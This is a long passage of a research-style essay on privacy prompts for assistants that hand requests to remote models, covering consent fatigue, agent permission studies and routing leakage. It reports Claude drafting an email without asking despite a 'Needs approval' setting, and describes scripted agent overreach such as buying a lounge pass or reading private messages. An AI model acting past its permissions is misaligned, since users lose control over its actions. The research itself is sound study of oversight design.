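In *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*, Apple defends the feature by saying that it works without sending Apple any photos or videos, and that Apple learns nothing about what they contain. If that is right, a permission prompt would warn people about a disclosure that doesn't happen. A commenter on Schneier's blog (2025) suggested another reason to turn the feature on by default. The method hides each person in a crowd of users, and few people turn on a feature themselves. The commenter didn't think this necessarily justified Apple's decision. Protecting other people's privacy is a weak reason to enroll someone without telling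 them, and most users would probably have kept the feature on if Apple had clearly notified them.

In terms of the first section's rule, Apple argues that E is close to zero. If E is 5 cents and a prompt takes 10 cents' worth of attention, asking the user costs more than it could save. But Johnson had no interest in the feature even if it worked flawlessly. For such a user V is zero, so any exposure is too much, and better encryption doesn't change that. Apple can estimate E for everyone at once, but it can't know V for each person without asking or watching what they do.

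The case for sending data to a server without asking first is stronger for Siri than for the photo search. Someone who asks Siri about painkillers has shown that they want an answer, while the photo search acted on pictures before anyone had searched. But the Siri user may still assume the answer comes from the phone. Pixel Envy judged the photo feature responsible in nearly every way but hard to trust, because Apple had explained it poorly and turned it on by default. Apple could avoid both criticisms with Siri by explaining the server's role once, before the first request leaves the device, and offering a way to refuse.

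## What repeated permission prompts do to people's attention

Asking permission before every handoff takes a few seconds of the user's time each time and can cause consent fatigue, whereas a single explanation before the first handoff takes a few seconds once.

Part of the reason is habituation, a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that the brain forms a model of a warning when a person first sees it, automatically compares later warnings with that model, and pays less attention to those that match. Consent fatigue is broader because it also covers deliberate shortcuts. Someone tired of prompts may choose to approve them all without reading, or turn them off.

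People may tap "Allow" out of habit or because they have thought about the request and want to accept it, and the tap alone can't show which. Someone who weighs each request might let the assistant send ChatGPT an email about taking leave if it omits the hospital's name but refuse if it includes the name, while someone tapping out of habit would allow both. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a person can carefully approve 100 harmless requests in a row. The most useful experiments therefore include a request that people have good reason to refuse and count how many refuse it.

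### Phone permissions and browser warnings

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied whether people noticed what their apps could do. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In a survey of 308 Android users, 17% said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. The researchers also watched 25 people install apps. Of the 24 they could assess, 4 looked at the permissions and 10 didn't know that the page listed any. Three of the others said they used to look but had stopped.

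Paying more attention would not have been enough to make most of these decisions informed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Of the people asked about it, 35% knew that it let an app place calls, and about 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card. Still, a fifth of the people in the observed group could describe a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

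In the spring and early summer of 2013, Chrome and Firefox recorded responses to about 25 million security warnings from users who had agreed to share such data. Users clicked through 7% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and 23% of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, which are more often false alarms, the rates were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Chrome users clicked through the most common connection error 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through warnings about expired certificates, a rarer error, 57% of the time, and half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. This difference is consistent with people paying less attention to warnings they see often, although an expired certificate may also get more attention because the site used to work.

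Brain scans show that people's response to a warning weakens as soon as they see it again. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a large drop in activity in the visual processing centers on the second viewing, with further drops after that. Vance and colleagues repeated the scans over a five-day working week and also tracked eye movements. They found that attention fell over the week and recovered only partly from one day to the next.

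Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment, because a scan doesn't show what people will decide. They had 102 students install and rank apps on their own phones from an app store built for the study. The students had first passed a quiz on four permissions they should always refuse, such as deleting photos or recording from the microphone at any time. At the start, they turned down 87% of the apps that asked for one of these. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same turned down only 55%. The students knew which permissions to refuse, so ignorance can't explain the fall. But they had to install three apps every weekday, which gave them a reason to hurry.

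The statistical model in the paper shows how the decline builds up. For warnings that always look the same, and leaving out the effect of rest days, it gives

ln(odds of refusing a risky app) = 2.08 − 0.027n

where n is the number of warnings the person has already seen. At n = 0, the odds are about 8 to 1, a refusal rate of 89%. Each warning lowers the odds by less than 3%. The average student saw 71 warnings in three weeks, and at n = 71 the odds are 1.2 to 1, a refusal rate of 54%. No single prompt does noticeable damage, so a designer can easily justify adding one more.

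### Wording, timing and design

The decline depends partly on the design of the warnings. A second group of students in the same experiment saw warnings whose colors, symbols and animations kept changing, and their refusal rate fell only from 87% to 76%. The odds that a student would refuse a risky app were also about twice as high after a break of at least a day, although the estimate is imprecise. Vance and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which the share of people who immediately noticed a change in a message fell by two-thirds when the message was shown more often.

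Google's redesign of Chrome's connection warning raised the share of warnings that users heeded from 37% to 62%, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues report in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). The new version used shorter, plainer text, made the safe choice a bright blue button and moved the risky one behind a link labeled "Advanced". However, in their surveys, which drew 7,537 responses, people understood the new text little better than the old.

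Visual techniques that steer users toward one answer are acceptable in a warning about a possible attack, because leaving the page is usually the safer choice. But no single answer to a handoff prompt is right for everyone. A user who refuses to send a question about painkillers to the remote model may get worse advice. A company that benefits from handoffs could also use these techniques to increase approvals, so a high approval rate wouldn't show that the prompt works well.

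Wording affects consent as well. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to agree when the request was polite or the buttons stressed that the choice was voluntary, and more likely to agree when the dialog looked like a software license. They argue that license agreements have trained people to accept such dialogs. If so, people may bring that habit from other software and give less than full attention even to the first handoff prompt on a new phone.

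### Cookie banners

Cookie banners are the best-known case of consent fatigue. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, more than 60% of popular websites in Europe displayed them. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) tested different banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. When visitors had to opt in to each use of their data, fewer than 0.1% allowed every use. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a later field experiment, found that users accepted all cookies more than half the time when the banner didn't steer them.

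The two figures probably differ so much because visitors can accept everything with one button, while opting in to each use takes several clicks. Farronato and colleagues found that putting an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted people toward whatever was easier to reach. An acceptance rate therefore depends on the banner's design as well as the visitor's wishes. A study of 680 popular UK websites, published in 2020, also found that only 11.8% had banners that met minimal requirements based on European law.

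In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting people store a preference in their browser, which most websites would have to respect. Websites would also have to let people refuse in one click and wait at least six months before asking again. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law, and its text gave websites and browser makers years to adapt after that. As of December 2026, people in the EU still answer banners one website at a time.

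### Approvals given to AI agents

Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, has traditionally asked its users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which Anthropic treats as a sign that people examine plans more closely. The difference may also have other causes, since most commands are routine and users can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

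A controlled test gives stronger evidence of inattention. Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue within the session can explain the decline but not the low starting point. The testers may have brought habits from other software, failed to understand the commands, or not cared much about a project that wasn't theirs. They worked in an environment made for the study and had little to lose. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most of its prompts with an automatic check, so an independent test on people's own projects would be valuable.

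Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files or having flaws that would allow it. Failures of user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the user approved a prompt that didn't reveal what the action would do. A few involved both problems.

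One uninformative prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains, and even a careful reader couldn't tell from the prompt what that code does. The 290 reports can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, because sessions that go well rarely produce a public report.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (48%) said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee said prompts defeated the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate how careful they are, so the true decline may be larger.

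About 77% of the respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This suggests that people can still pay attention to a rare prompt about something that matters. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat them as evidence of what the user wants.

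### How far this applies to a phone assistant

The coding studies make it likely that frequent handoff prompts would also lose people's attention, but the percentages in those studies are a poor guide to the size of the effect. A coding session can produce hundreds of prompts, many about commands that even programmers find hard to interpret. A phone assistant would ask less often, and its user has usually just typed the request and knows what it contains.

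But if the assistant attaches old messages to the leave request, a prompt that reads only "Send this to ChatGPT?" hides the part that matters, just as the prompt about "python3 setup.py" does.

Programmers' sense of what is risky may also be a bad model for privacy. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% were more willing to grant an agent permission when it could only read files. But the privacy risk in a handoff is that a company will read something sensitive, such as the fact that a user takes lithium, and this can't be undone the way a deleted file can often be restored from a backup. Many respondents did recognize this risk when the question was specific, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

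No published study seems to have measured how people answer an assistant's "send this to ChatGPT?" prompt, and Apple and OpenAI don't appear to have published approval rates. The older Siri would suit such a study because it suggests ChatGPT on its own. A good experiment would run for several weeks on volunteers' own phones. In some prompts, the request to be sent would include an irrelevant private detail, such as the name of a hospital, and the researchers would record how often volunteers noticed it and whether that rate fell over the weeks.

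### How many prompts a week

The number of prompts depends on what triggers them. The table assumes that the assistant hands off 30% of requests and that its privacy detector flags 14%, the rate in the earlier false-alarm example. The third row assumes that whether a request is flagged is unrelated to whether it is handed off. Medical questions are often both sensitive and hard, so the real number would probably be higher. The last row assumes that every request has four steps and that the assistant asks before each step it sends to the remote model.

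| When the assistant asks | 5 requests a day | 20 requests a day | 50 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every handoff | 11 a week | 42 a week | 105 a week |
| For every flagged request | 5 | 20 | 49 |
| Only for flagged requests that need a handoff | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Before every remote step of a four-step task | 42 | 168 | 420 |

The students in the app-store experiment saw about 24 warnings a week. Someone who makes 20 requests a day and has to approve every handoff would see as many prompts in 12 days as the students saw in three weeks. If the assistant asked only about flagged requests that needed a handoff, the same number of prompts would be spread over about 12 weeks, leaving more time for attention to recover.

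Prompts can also stop being worthwhile as users' attention falls. In the false-alarm example, 140 prompts took $14 worth of the user's attention and could prevent $225 of harm if the user caught every unwanted disclosure. A user who caught 55%, the students' refusal rate at the end of the experiment, would prevent about $124. At the 5% that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts, the user would prevent about $11, less than the $14 of attention. These rates come from other kinds of prompt, but they show that a prompt worth showing to a new user can waste the time of someone who has seen hundreds.

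### What an informed answer requires

According to Felt and colleagues' work on browser warnings, an informed user should understand where the threat comes from, which data is at risk and how likely a false alarm is. Similarly, a user deciding on a handoff should know who would receive the request and on what terms, exactly what would leave the device, and how much better the answer is likely to be. The user also needs to know what happens if they refuse. If the choice is between ChatGPT and no answer, many people will accept terms they would reject if the phone could give a decent answer itself.

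For the medicine question, a prompt could read: "Send this question to ChatGPT? It mentions your hysterectomy and that you take lithium. You are signed in, so OpenAI may keep it and use it for training. Your phone can answer instead, but is more likely to get drug interactions wrong." If the assistant would also send old messages, the prompt should show them too.

The last sentence of this prompt would be the hardest for Apple to write, because it depends on estimating whether the local model can answer. The sentence about training would also have to change with the user's account settings. Moving the details behind a "Learn more" link would shorten the prompt, but few people would see them. In the 2013 browser data, Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" explanation for only 1.6% of connection warnings.

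The prompt has 42 words and takes about ten seconds to read. Someone who sees it 6 times a week would spend a minute reading it. At 42 times a week, it would take seven minutes, and most people would probably stop reading it long before the end of the first month.

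## Standing rules, predicted choices and automatic review

An assistant can keep people reading its prompts by showing fewer of them. It can apply one answer to later requests (a standing rule), predict what the user would say, or have software review the request in the user's place. Each relies on an assumption about what the user wants. The first measurements of how often such assumptions fail came from Android phones.

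### When a first answer stops fitting

In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week. Apps used sensitive permissions, such as those for location and text messages, about 213 times an hour, which is too often to ask the user each time. Shown examples from their week, participants said they would have blocked 35% of them. They would have blocked 29% of requests from the app on the screen and 43% of those from apps running out of sight. Someone who lets an app see their location while they use it may not want it to keep looking afterwards.

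*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), a larger study, tested the rule that iPhones and newer Android phones use, which is to ask the user the first time an app requests a type of data and then reuse the answer. Participants, 131 in all, used modified phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. For the median participant, the first answer differed from 15.4% of later ones. The paper cites the 2015 study as showing that first answers fail more than half the time, but the error rate in its own data is much lower.

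The median obscures a difference between two groups of participants. The first answer was right 93% of the time for the just over half who allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, but only 64% of the time for the others, who varied their answers with the situation. For this second group, asking separately about apps running out of sight raised the average number of prompts from 12 to 16 and left accuracy unchanged.

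A learned model did better with the same 12 prompts, lowering the median error rate to 3.2%. It combined other people's answers with the user's own, and used information about which app was on the screen and whether the app requesting data was visible. For people who varied their answers, however, the model removed only 43% of the errors, so about one prediction in five was still wrong. The participants' refusals also didn't block anything, so they never found out what they would have lost by refusing.

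Handoffs have the same weakness when one permission covers all later requests. A user might first see the prompt when asking ChatGPT for a dinner recipe, and agree. If the assistant reuses that answer, it will also send the question about painkillers and lithium that the user asks months later. Wijesekera and colleagues describe a similar problem on Android, where most first prompts concerned requests that revealed nothing sensitive, yet the answers also applied to later requests that revealed sensitive information.

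### Rules written in advance

People could instead decide what they want before any request arrives. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an AI agent through the same simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up in the evening. The agent attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

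The participants used one of three designs:

- Under individual approval, they allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- Under automatic review, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5) had already allowed eight actions, and participants decided the other ten.
- Under rules written in advance, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

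| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the agent asked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual approval | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| Rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, although that difference wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules did not save a statistically significant amount of time compared with individual approval once Yan included the time spent setting them. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

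The rules had little effect because participants set most of them to "ask" (114 of 140), with 16 set to "never" and 10 to "allow". When the agent then asked, participants usually agreed. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 individually, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

The approval rate was high partly because of who saw the prompts. People who had chosen "never" for private information didn't see a prompt about private messages, so those who did were probably more willing to say yes. But this can't explain why more overreach went through in total. Counting both automatic decisions and prompts, the agent read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with rules (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 who had to approve each action (35%).

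Yan describes the result as a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule. Someone can be wary of an agent reading their messages and still not want to forbid it in every future case. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious compromise. In the private-information category, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no necessary ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" because they couldn't know in advance what the rule would cover.

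The categories were also broad. Before setting their rules, participants judged two examples from each category. In 66 of the 140 cases their two answers differed, and 53 of those cases led to an "ask" rule. More specific rules might therefore have produced firm decisions more often. The study can't show why people with rules approved more when asked. Perhaps having set a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

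Yan later recruited extra people only for the rules group instead of assigning them at random, which weakens the comparison. In the original randomized sample, rules still did 25.0 points worse than individual approval, but only 16 people in that sample had used rules.

The study concerns agents' actions, so its results may not apply to handoffs. Nobody had asked the agent to buy a lounge pass, so the participant lost little by refusing it. A user who asks about painkillers wants an answer, and the disclosure is a side effect of getting a better one, so approving two-thirds of such handoffs could be sensible. The reluctance to commit seems more likely to apply to handoffs too, because a rule about "health information" would be at least as broad as Yan's categories.

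### Predicting the user's choice

If people won't write firm rules, software might infer them from earlier choices. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. In scenarios about travel, health, finance and other subjects, participants decided whether the assistant could share a specific piece of data with a specific tool. They could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that occasion only.

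The researchers' predictor has two parts. One finds people who have made similar choices and uses their decisions. The other gives a language model the first part's confident predictions, the user's own past decisions and some facts about the user. Together they predicted 85.1% of choices correctly, only about 16 percentage points better than always guessing "share", which would have been right 69% of the time. With no history of the user's decisions, the predictor scored 66.9%, slightly below that simple guess. Decisions from one to four earlier queries raised the figure to 77.7%.

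Wu and colleagues suggest acting only on confident predictions and leaving the rest to the user. At a strict confidence threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but only 25.9% of requests met it. If the same share held for handoffs, a user who would otherwise see 42 prompts a week would still see about 31. The researchers didn't test this combination with users, so we don't know whether people would answer the remaining prompts more carefully.

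The scores also leave out the hardest cases, because the test included only "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of the total. In the other cases, people wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which resembles the preference for "ask" in Yan's study. A predictor that turned these answers into permanent choices would override people's clear wish to be asked.

Even a perfect predictor of users' choices would copy their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. An assistant that learned from someone who often sent hospital names with requests for emails would keep sending them. An assistant that can predict what the user would allow therefore still has to work out what the remote model needs.

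Accuracy was 87.1% for health and fitness scenarios, 63.6% for employment details and 59.1% for payment details. The health figure looks encouraging for the medicine question, though people may feel differently about an AI company than about the recipients in those scenarios, which were services such as a hospital booking tool. The predictor also used OpenAI's o3-mini, which read the user's query. A phone would need a local model for this step, because otherwise it would disclose the request before predicting whether the user would object.

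### Limiting what an approval covers

Another approach still lets the user decide but limits what each decision covers. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and typically offer "allow once" or "always allow" for each tool. "Always allow" covers everything the tool can do, so a user who chooses it for a file search in a sales folder also approves a later search of their entire home directory.

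Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, present a program called ConLeash that attaches a boundary to each approval. It describes every action by four properties: where the input comes from (i), where the output goes (o), how sensitive the data is (s), and what effects the action has (e), such as reading or deleting. A new action, with properties i to e, may run without a prompt if it fits inside a boundary the user has already approved, with properties i′ to e′:

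i ≤ i′, o ≤ o′, s ≤ s′ and e ⊆ e′

Here ≤ means "no broader or more sensitive than", and ⊆ means that the new action has no effects beyond the approved ones. If any of the four conditions fails, ConLeash prompts the user again and offers a choice of wider boundaries. In the file example, the user can allow searches in the current file only or throughout the sales folder. A search of the home directory would then trigger a new prompt.

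Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". ConLeash tracks sensitive data from step to step, so an agent can't get around this rule by compressing a file before emailing it.

In a test on 984 recorded sequences of tool use, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless actions run without a prompt and caught 99.4% of actions that went beyond what the user had approved. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 boundary crossings (95.5%). In a study with 16 participants, people gave lasting approvals with boundaries 3.5 times as often as they gave unlimited ones under the ordinary design. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

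These results suggest that people will commit to a rule if it is narrow enough. Part of the problem with Yan's four categories may be that they were too broad. But only 16 people took part, and their preference for a design doesn't show that they make better decisions with it. A longer study would need to check whether people choose sensible boundaries or pick the widest one to stop the prompts.

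A phone could apply the same idea to handoffs, although Li and colleagues didn't design ConLeash for that. Suppose the user has agreed to send dates and work details to ChatGPT, without being signed in, for help with emails.

| Later request | Inside the boundary? | What the phone does |
|---|---|---|
| A leave email with only the dates | Yes | Sends it |
| The same email with the operation and hospital | No, because it adds health information | Removes them or asks |
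| The email with only the dates, after the user has signed in to ChatGPT | No, because different data terms apply | Asks |
| The medicine question | No, because both the information and the purpose are new | Asks or answers locally |

The phone can check the recipient and the login exactly, just as ConLeash can check a folder name. It is much worse at recognizing health information or the purpose of a request. If the detector misses a reference to the operation, the request will appear to fit the boundary, and the phone will send it without a prompt.

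Yan had the same problem when building software to sort agents' tools into categories. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The software had confidently misclassified most of the missed tools.

### Interruption and protection

Two surveys from 2026 examine how designers balance interruptions against protection. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent systems in use as of April. Fifteen of the systems ask for approval while the agent works, 16 let users set limits such as permitted folders, and 14 accept written rules. They argue that none of these methods combines low effort with strong protection:

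- Approving each action protects well in principle but demands the most attention while the agent is working.
- Limits on what an agent can reach take less effort, but each "always allow" widens them and nothing narrows them again.
- Formal rules can be strict, but most users can't write them. Rules in ordinary language are easier to write, but it is often the agent itself that has to interpret and obey them.

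The researchers based this ranking on their own judgment, not on measurements. Yan's results suggest that it ranks approval too high, because participants who had to approve each action still let 40% of the overreach through.

Wang and colleagues also argue that people must stay involved, because only the user knows what they want, and a request rarely states all of it. As support, they note that none of the 21 systems relied on a language model alone to check actions against the user's intent. Some coding agents do combine automatic review with users' own rules, however, and Yan gives Claude Code's auto mode as an example. Missing information is still a problem for handoffs, because no reviewer can tell from the medicine question whether this user minds OpenAI knowing about the lithium.

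*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed systems with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. It found that the commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to use automatic review that users could barely see or control. In a test between late May and early June, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the relevant setting was "Needs approval". Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. That inference may have been reasonable, but users would expect to be asked first under that setting.

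Any standing rule needs to let users change or withdraw a permission later, but only six of the 21 proposals clearly do. Only one of the 21 covered users who want to keep data from the company that runs the agent. Research on agent permissions has mostly dealt with outside attackers and agents' mistakes, so it offers little direct guidance for handoffs, where the main concern is the company receiving the data.

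Yan's experiment gives limited evidence of what automatic review could do. The reviewing model referred ten actions to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The participants then approved almost half of the overreach. If the software had blocked all ten actions instead, it would have stopped all the overreach but also three of the 11 necessary actions. The reviewing model was better than the participants at spotting actions nobody had requested, but it judged only 18 scripted actions, none of them designed to deceive it.

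For a handoff, the reviewer would have to run on the phone, where the available models are much weaker than Claude Sonnet 5. Its job would also be harder, because a reviewer can recognize an action nobody requested by comparing it with the task, but judging a disclosure requires knowing how the user feels about the recipient.

### Four policies for a handoff

An assistant's maker could combine these methods in many ways. The table shows how four simple policies would treat the two sample requests. The rule in the second row is "health information may go to the device maker's protected servers but never to ChatGPT".

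| Policy | Leave request | Medicine question |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The user sees a prompt before getting help with a routine email | The user decides whether a better answer is worth revealing the lithium |
| Rules by topic and destination | The request may go to the protected servers, including the hospital's name | The question may go to the protected servers, but not to ChatGPT even if ChatGPT would answer better |
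| Automatic decision with a visible record | The phone removes the operation and hospital, sends the rest and lists what it sent | The phone sends the whole question and lists it afterwards |
| Handoff only when the user names the remote model | The local model writes the email | The local model answers, unless the user asks for another model |

Asking each time works best for rare, high-stakes requests where only the user knows how much the disclosure matters, such as the medicine question. The first section estimated that a better answer to that question was worth about $38, far more than the 10 cents' worth of attention a prompt takes. For the leave email, the gain was only 13 cents, and the prompt would use up most of it. The main weakness of asking each time is habituation. After dozens of prompts about emails, the user would be tapping "Allow" out of habit by the time the question about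 lithium appears.

Rules suit someone with a firm objection to a particular company. "Send nothing to ChatGPT" needs no judgment about topics, so ordinary software can enforce it without error. Rules also suit people like the Android participants who gave nearly the same answer every time. The main weakness of rules is that one topic can cover requests that deserve different treatment. A rule that allows health information lets the phone send the hospital's name with the leave request, while one that forbids it keeps the medicine question from a model that might answer it better. A rule could allow health details only when the question is about health, but the phone would then have to judge the purpose of each request.

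An automatic decision with a visible record is most useful for frequent requests that reveal little, especially if they go to a server whose operator can't read them. The leave email fits well once the phone has removed any mention of the operation and the hospital. The user sees no prompt but can check the record. If they find that the hospital's name was sent anyway, they can add a rule for next time.

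Its main weakness is that the record comes too late to stop the handoff it describes. Wijesekera and colleagues note that a user can always grant access later, but can't take back data that an app has already received. For an agent's reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A countdown before a handoff would also let the user cancel, but it would delay the answer and the user would have to be watching the screen. Mistakes could also be frequent. When the predictor in Wu and colleagues' study had to decide every case, it would have shared data in 15% of the cases where people had answered "never".

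Siri AI waits for the user to name ChatGPT before handing it a request. This policy works best for people who know what each model is good at and who runs it. Because the user names the model deliberately, the assistant doesn't need to predict a preference or interrupt. The user chooses the recipient but can still reveal more than they intended, for example by pasting in a message that mentions a hospital.

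The main weakness is that people have to recognize when a local answer is poor. The assistant could add a warning to its answer, such as "I'm not reliable on drug interactions, and a larger model may do better", without sending anything or proposing a particular company. This would help only if the assistant could detect when its answer was doubtful. If it added the same warning to every medical answer, people would soon skip it, as they do with permission prompts.

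## What routing records reveal and how a router can learn from many users

A list of handoffs helps users check what left their phone, but it can also help someone else work out what they asked about, because the router reads each request before choosing where to send it. Suppose a phone hands off 30% of non-medical requests and keeps every medical one. Out of 20 requests, a person who asks nothing medical would have about six handoffs, while a person whose requests are half medical would have about three. Someone who could count requests and handoffs could begin to tell these two people apart without reading anything they wrote.

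### Gaps by topic

Chen measured this effect in October 2026 on 1.7 million real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The main test used a RouteLLM router, set to send half of the non-sensitive requests to the stronger of two models. Length also affects routing, so Chen compared sensitive requests with others of similar length. Gaps are in percentage points, and the last column shows results for a second router, notdiamond-0001.

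| Topic | Sent to the stronger model | Other requests of similar length | Gap | Gap, second router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 19.2% | 52.3% | −33.1 | −15.4 |
| Harassment | 35.1% | 54.4% | −19.3 | −16.6 |
| Self-harm | 34.2% | 52.8% | −18.6 | −2.8 |
| Sexual | 80.3% | 70.1% | +10.2 | −5.4 |
| Violence | 73.5% | 66.4% | +7.1 | −5.4 |

If a phone used the RouteLLM router with the stronger model running remotely, most medical questions would stay on the device and most sexual ones would go to the remote model.

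The evidence is strongest for harassment and self-harm. Before obtaining the data, Chen predicted gaps of at least 10 points, and then found gaps of 31.6 and 23.8. However, 61% of the harassment requests repeated prompts from data Chen had already explored. After seeing the results, Chen decided to leave such repeats out of the table for these two topics. Without them, the gaps shrink but still pass, except that the second router's self-harm gap could be zero.

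The medical results are exploratory. A language model labeled requests as medical, but a second AI model confirmed only 70% of those labels, below the 85% Chen had required.

Good answers don't seem to require gaps this large. On a benchmark with known correct answers, the two routers sent questions on medicine, psychology, human sexuality and law to the stronger model 13 to 42 points less often than other questions. An ideal router with advance information on where the stronger model would do better had gaps of only 1 to 11 points.

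### What twenty decisions reveal

A single decision is weak evidence. Chen shows that an observer who sees only one can tell a medical request from another with

AUROC = ½ + ½ × |p_medical − p_other|

where each p is the share sent to the stronger model. Without matching for length, the shares differed by 30.8 points, which gives 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing.

Routing decisions reveal more about a person as they accumulate across requests. Chen compared people who asked medical questions at least a fifth of the time with people who asked none. The number of a person's first 20 requests that went to the stronger model separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.71. This was below the 0.75 target Chen had set, and the result also depends on the doubtful medical labels. Request length alone scored 0.54. A router that sorts requests by subject scored 0.92. That is probably an overestimate, because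 the router's own labels helped select which requests the language model judged.

An AUROC of 0.71 is too low to identify individuals reliably. Only about 6% of the people tested often asked medical questions, so an employer who singled out the highest-scoring staff would probably be wrong about most of them. With 50 requests, the AUROC rose only to 0.74.

### How a phone differs from a company gateway

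Chen's results apply most directly to gateways, software that forwards a company's requests to various models and keeps records for billing. Chen surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms, and at least six can record who made each request and which model handled it, without keeping the text. An administrator could therefore see a pattern in these records even if the company had turned off content logging for privacy.

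A gateway handles requests to both models, but on a phone the local model's answers leave no record elsewhere. The operator of the remote model therefore sees the requests handed to it but can't count those answered locally. It can also read the requests it receives, unless they go to a protected server, and their text usually reveals far more than their number. The pattern of handoffs becomes informative if someone has both counts, for example because the phone maker collects usage statistics on local answers. Such statistics deserve protection even when they contain no text.

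*Large Language Models over Networks* (2026), a survey of systems that combine devices and servers, points out that switching models in mid-conversation means transferring the earlier messages. If the phone answers the medicine question itself and then hands off a harmless follow-up, it may send the mention of lithium as context. Leaving the question out would avoid this, but the remote model might then misunderstand the follow-up.

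Routing requests by sensitivity leaves the clearest pattern in the records. If a phone sends health questions to one server and everything else to another, anyone who can see which server received a request can tell whether it was about health.

### Defenses that worked and failed

Chen tested ways to change the RouteLLM router's decisions after it had scored each request. The table's last two columns give the AUROC after 20 requests for someone who sees only a total and for someone who sees the full log.

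| Defense | Medical gap | From the total | From the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −33.1 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Replace half of the decisions with coin flips | −16.4 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Keep one model for a whole conversation | −32.1 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Keep one model for each person | −20.0 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Equal shares by topic, quick classifier | −15.1 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Equal shares by topic, perfect labels | −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
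| Exactly half of each person's requests | −4.7 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

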